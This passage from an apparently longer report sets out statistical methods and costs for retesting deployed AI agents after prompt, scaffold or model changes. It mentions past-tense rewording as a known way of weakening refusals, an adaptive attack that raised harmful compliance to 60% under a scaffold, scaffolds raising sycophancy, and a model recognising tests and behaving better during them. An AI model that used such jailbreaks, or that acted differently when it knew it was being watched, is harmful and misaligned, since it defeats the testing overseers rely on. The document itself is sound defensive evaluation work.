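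The best way to choose the set depends on what the operator wants from it. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 ways of picking a fifth of the tasks in each of ten benchmarks, using published results for 12 to 101 agents per benchmark. One good method sorts tasks into categories by features such as their source, their length and whether they include an error message, then takes one task from each category in turn. On a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, the success rate on the 100 tasks chosen this way differed from the rate on all 500 by a median of 1.8 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for a random choice.

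Another method uses a language model to rate each task's difficulty and runs the hardest tasks first. It found 53 failures in 100 tasks, while random selection found about 27. But its estimate of the overall success rate was off by almost 26 percentage points. The operator therefore needs representative tasks to track the average success rate and hard tasks to find faults, and should report the two scores separately. These benchmarks measure ability, and nobody has shown that a model can rate the difficulty of safety tests equally well.

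Testing more kinds of task seems to matter more than running more tasks of each kind. Hardy and colleagues projected that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75. Their result concerns differences between models, not changes in one agent, but a fixed set drawn from a single kind of task would miss faults that appear only in other kinds.

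A set of 100 tasks will reveal a large drop in scores but not a slow decline. If about 13% of results flip when an unchanged agent runs again, as in the small customer-service rerun, two runs of 100 tasks will differ by around 3.6 points through chance. With so few tasks, the 5.8-point drop from the reworded instructions could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

### How many requests a refusal test needs

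Suppose an agent complies with 2% of harmful requests, and a new prompt raises this to 10%. The operator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, the standard formula, found in online calculators such as *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare 2 Proportions*, gives the number of requests for each version:

$$n=\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{p_1-p_2}\right)^2=(0.0196+0.09)\left(\frac{2.80}{0.08}\right)^2\approx 134.$$

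Other versions of the formula give slightly different results, so 140 is a sensible round number. An exact test, which is stricter when harmful answers are rare, needs about 160.

With 50 requests, the operator would expect one harmful answer from the old version and five from the new one, but two identical versions would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. A 50-request test would detect the rise only about 40% of the time by the same approximation, and about 20% of the time with an exact test. Fifty requests were plenty for Lee and colleagues to see DrugAgent raise GPT-5.2's harmful compliance by 70 points, but a test of that size would usually miss a rise of 8 points.

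The requests also have to be independent. Lee and colleagues tried each of their 50 requests three times, which gives 150 answers but not 150 independent ones, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. If the correlation between answers to the same request is 0.5, the 150 answers are worth about

$$\frac{150}{1+(3-1)\times 0.5}=75$$

independent ones. Rewording a request has the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with it by treating a question and all its paraphrases as one unit when calculating uncertainty. It also cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Giving both versions the same requests and comparing them one request at a time recovers some of the lost precision.

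An operator that runs many tests will also get false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%, if nothing has changed. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, can correct for this with Holm's method, which requires the strongest of 20 results to be significant at the 0.25% level. In the refusal example, that would raise the number of requests needed from 134 to about 256. It may take fewer requests to skip the correction and repeat any test that raises an alarm, using new requests.

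The operator should fix the scoring rule before seeing any results, because the choice of rule can determine whether a change looks like an improvement or a decline. In one version of their test, Lee and colleagues reworded all 50 requests in the past tense, a known way of weakening refusals. Placing GPT-5.6-Luna in STELLA then lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 26.7% to 22.7%, but raised the share of requests that succeeded at least once in three tries from 36% to 40%. Results also vary by chance. Three identical runs of DrugAgent with GPT-5.2 on these reworded requests gave rates of 50%, 30% and 26%.

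Tests repeated after a scaffold change need to include adaptive attacks as well as direct requests. When Lee and colleagues made harmful requests to GPT-5.5 directly, the CACTUS scaffold raised compliance only from 4% to 8%. They then used an automated attack that rewrites each request in response to the model's earlier answers. It succeeded on 2% of requests without CACTUS and 60% with it.

### What a full and a partial retest cost

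Published prices per run vary widely. Bhardwaj (2026) calculates in *AgentAssay* that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario. At an assumed $5 to $15 a run, checking 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. But Bhardwaj's experiments with simpler agents cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about three cents each. In Asgari and colleagues' data, running all 500 programming tasks cost $225, or 45 cents a task.

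The table estimates the cost of retesting a hypothetical customer-service agent after a prompt edit. The assumed costs are 45 cents for a short run and $10 for a long task. The cost of the partial capability test is the $47 that Asgari and colleagues report for 100 representative tasks.

| Test | Full retest | Cost | Partial retest | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 500 tasks | $225 | 100 representative tasks | $47 |
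| Refusal | 140 requests | $63 | 140 requests | $63 |
| Cooperation | 140 games | $63 | 140 games | $63 |
| Long tasks | 140 tasks | $1,400 | 20 hardest tasks | $200 |
| Total for one version | 920 runs | $1,751 | 400 runs | $373 |
| Total for old and new versions | 1,840 runs | $3,502 | 800 runs | $746 |

If the operator edits the prompt every week, full retests cost about $182,000 a year and partial retests about $39,000, not counting the time people spend reading the results.

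The partial retest keeps the refusal and cooperation tests at full size. Cutting every test to a fifth would leave only 28 harmful requests, too few to detect much. An operator short of money is better off running a few tests at full size and recording the others as not done.

Long tasks make up 80% of the cost of a full retest, so they are the obvious place to save, but running fewer of them leaves more uncertainty about the failure rate. If the agent completes 20 long tasks without a serious failure, its true failure rate on such tasks could still be as high as 14%, since $0.86^{20}\approx 0.05$. Someone should therefore read the records of those 20 runs for near misses, such as an attempt to use a forbidden tool.

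Stopping tests early can save more. Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, inconclusive, to the usual pass and fail. After each run, a sequential test checks whether the evidence is strong enough for a verdict. Stopping early reduced the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments. An agent that has become much worse fails after a few runs, which leaves the operator more money to test close cases.

Detecting small differences is still expensive. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a 2-point difference in a benchmark score with 80% power takes nine full runs of each agent when scores vary by a typical amount. At $225 a run, testing both versions costs $4,050. Most operators should decide in advance not to look for differences that small.

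### The procedure

The following steps put these results in order:

1. Save the old configuration, including the exact prompt, tool descriptions, scaffold code, model version and a copy of the memory, so that the old and new versions can run side by side.
2. Skip a test only if it never calls the model and uses no changed code, or if the model would receive identical text and the same code would handle its output.
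3. Run the small fixed set on both versions on the same day. If the new version fails badly, stop and repair it before paying for anything else.
4. Rank the remaining tests by likely effect and harm.
5. Choose the sample size, the scoring rule and the largest acceptable decline for each test. Then run the tests from the top of the list until the budget runs out.
6. Treat an inconclusive result as a failure if the possible harm is serious and irreversible. Otherwise release the change to a few users and keep testing.
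7. If something got worse, undo the parts of the change one at a time to find the cause, and add the failure to the fixed set.
8. Run the fixed set on a schedule even when nobody has announced a change, and test saved copies of the memory after a set number of interactions.

For the ranking in step 4, an operator can estimate how much harm each test is likely to prevent per dollar:

$$\text{priority}=\frac{P(\text{worse})\times\text{harm}\times P(\text{test detects it})}{\text{cost}}.$$

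Suppose an operator adds a payment tool to an agent. The operator guesses a 10% chance that the agent now refuses fewer harmful requests and scores that harm at 100. The refusal test would detect the change 80% of the time and costs $126 to run on both versions, so its priority is 0.1 × 100 × 0.8 / 126, or about 0.063. For the capability test, the operator guesses a 30% chance of a decline and scores the harm at 5. That test has the same chance of detection and costs $94, so its priority is about 0.013. The operator should run the refusal test first, even if the real chance of fewer refusals is only a quarter of the guess.

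The guesses should improve as the operator records which tests each change affected. Published results can supply the first guesses, but one study that found no effect is a weak reason to enter a chance near zero. Scaffolds barely changed average sycophancy in Gringras's experiments, but *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that scaffolds raised it by 12.8 points across six models.

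### Where the comparison with people fails

A parolee's file from last year still describes the same person, but an operator's test results can go out of date overnight if the developer replaces the model. The old test records are still worth keeping because the operator can reuse the questions on the new model, and the old scores show what users were getting before the change.

Unlike officers, operators can also change one layer of an agent and hold the rest fixed. Testing one layer at a time works less well when a fault comes from a combination of changes, as GPT-4o's sycophancy may have. With two versions of each of the six layers in the table, there are $2^6=64$ configurations, and changing one layer at a time covers only seven of them. It is safer to test the complete new configuration first and remove changes one by one only if it fails.

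Identical copies of an agent also share their faults. Suppose 1,000 people on parole each have an independent 5% chance of offending this month. About 50 will offend, very probably between 36 and 64. Now suppose an update has a 5% chance of containing a fault that makes an agent approve fraudulent refunds, and 1,000 shops run identical copies. The expected number of faulty agents is also 50, but the real number will be either 0 or 1,000. Anyone who discovers the fault in one shop can exploit it in all the others. But testing one copy gives information about every copy, which justifies spending far more on that test than on assessing one parolee. This benefit shrinks once the copies build up different memories.

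Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. People on probation can do this too, but an officer can check what they say against police records and talk to their families. Even if the old and new versions take the same test, a new version that is better at recognising tests can score higher while its conduct in real use stays the same or gets worse. Models can react to small signs of what a task is for, as GPT-6 Astra did with safety research.

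The operator's own logs are its best substitute for the officer's outside sources. The operator can build tests from recorded real tasks, run them in a closed copy of the working environment, and have people check a random sample of real sessions against the same rules. If the agent breaks a rule in 1% of test tasks but in 4% of comparable real ones, the operator should not rely on the test to approve the next change.
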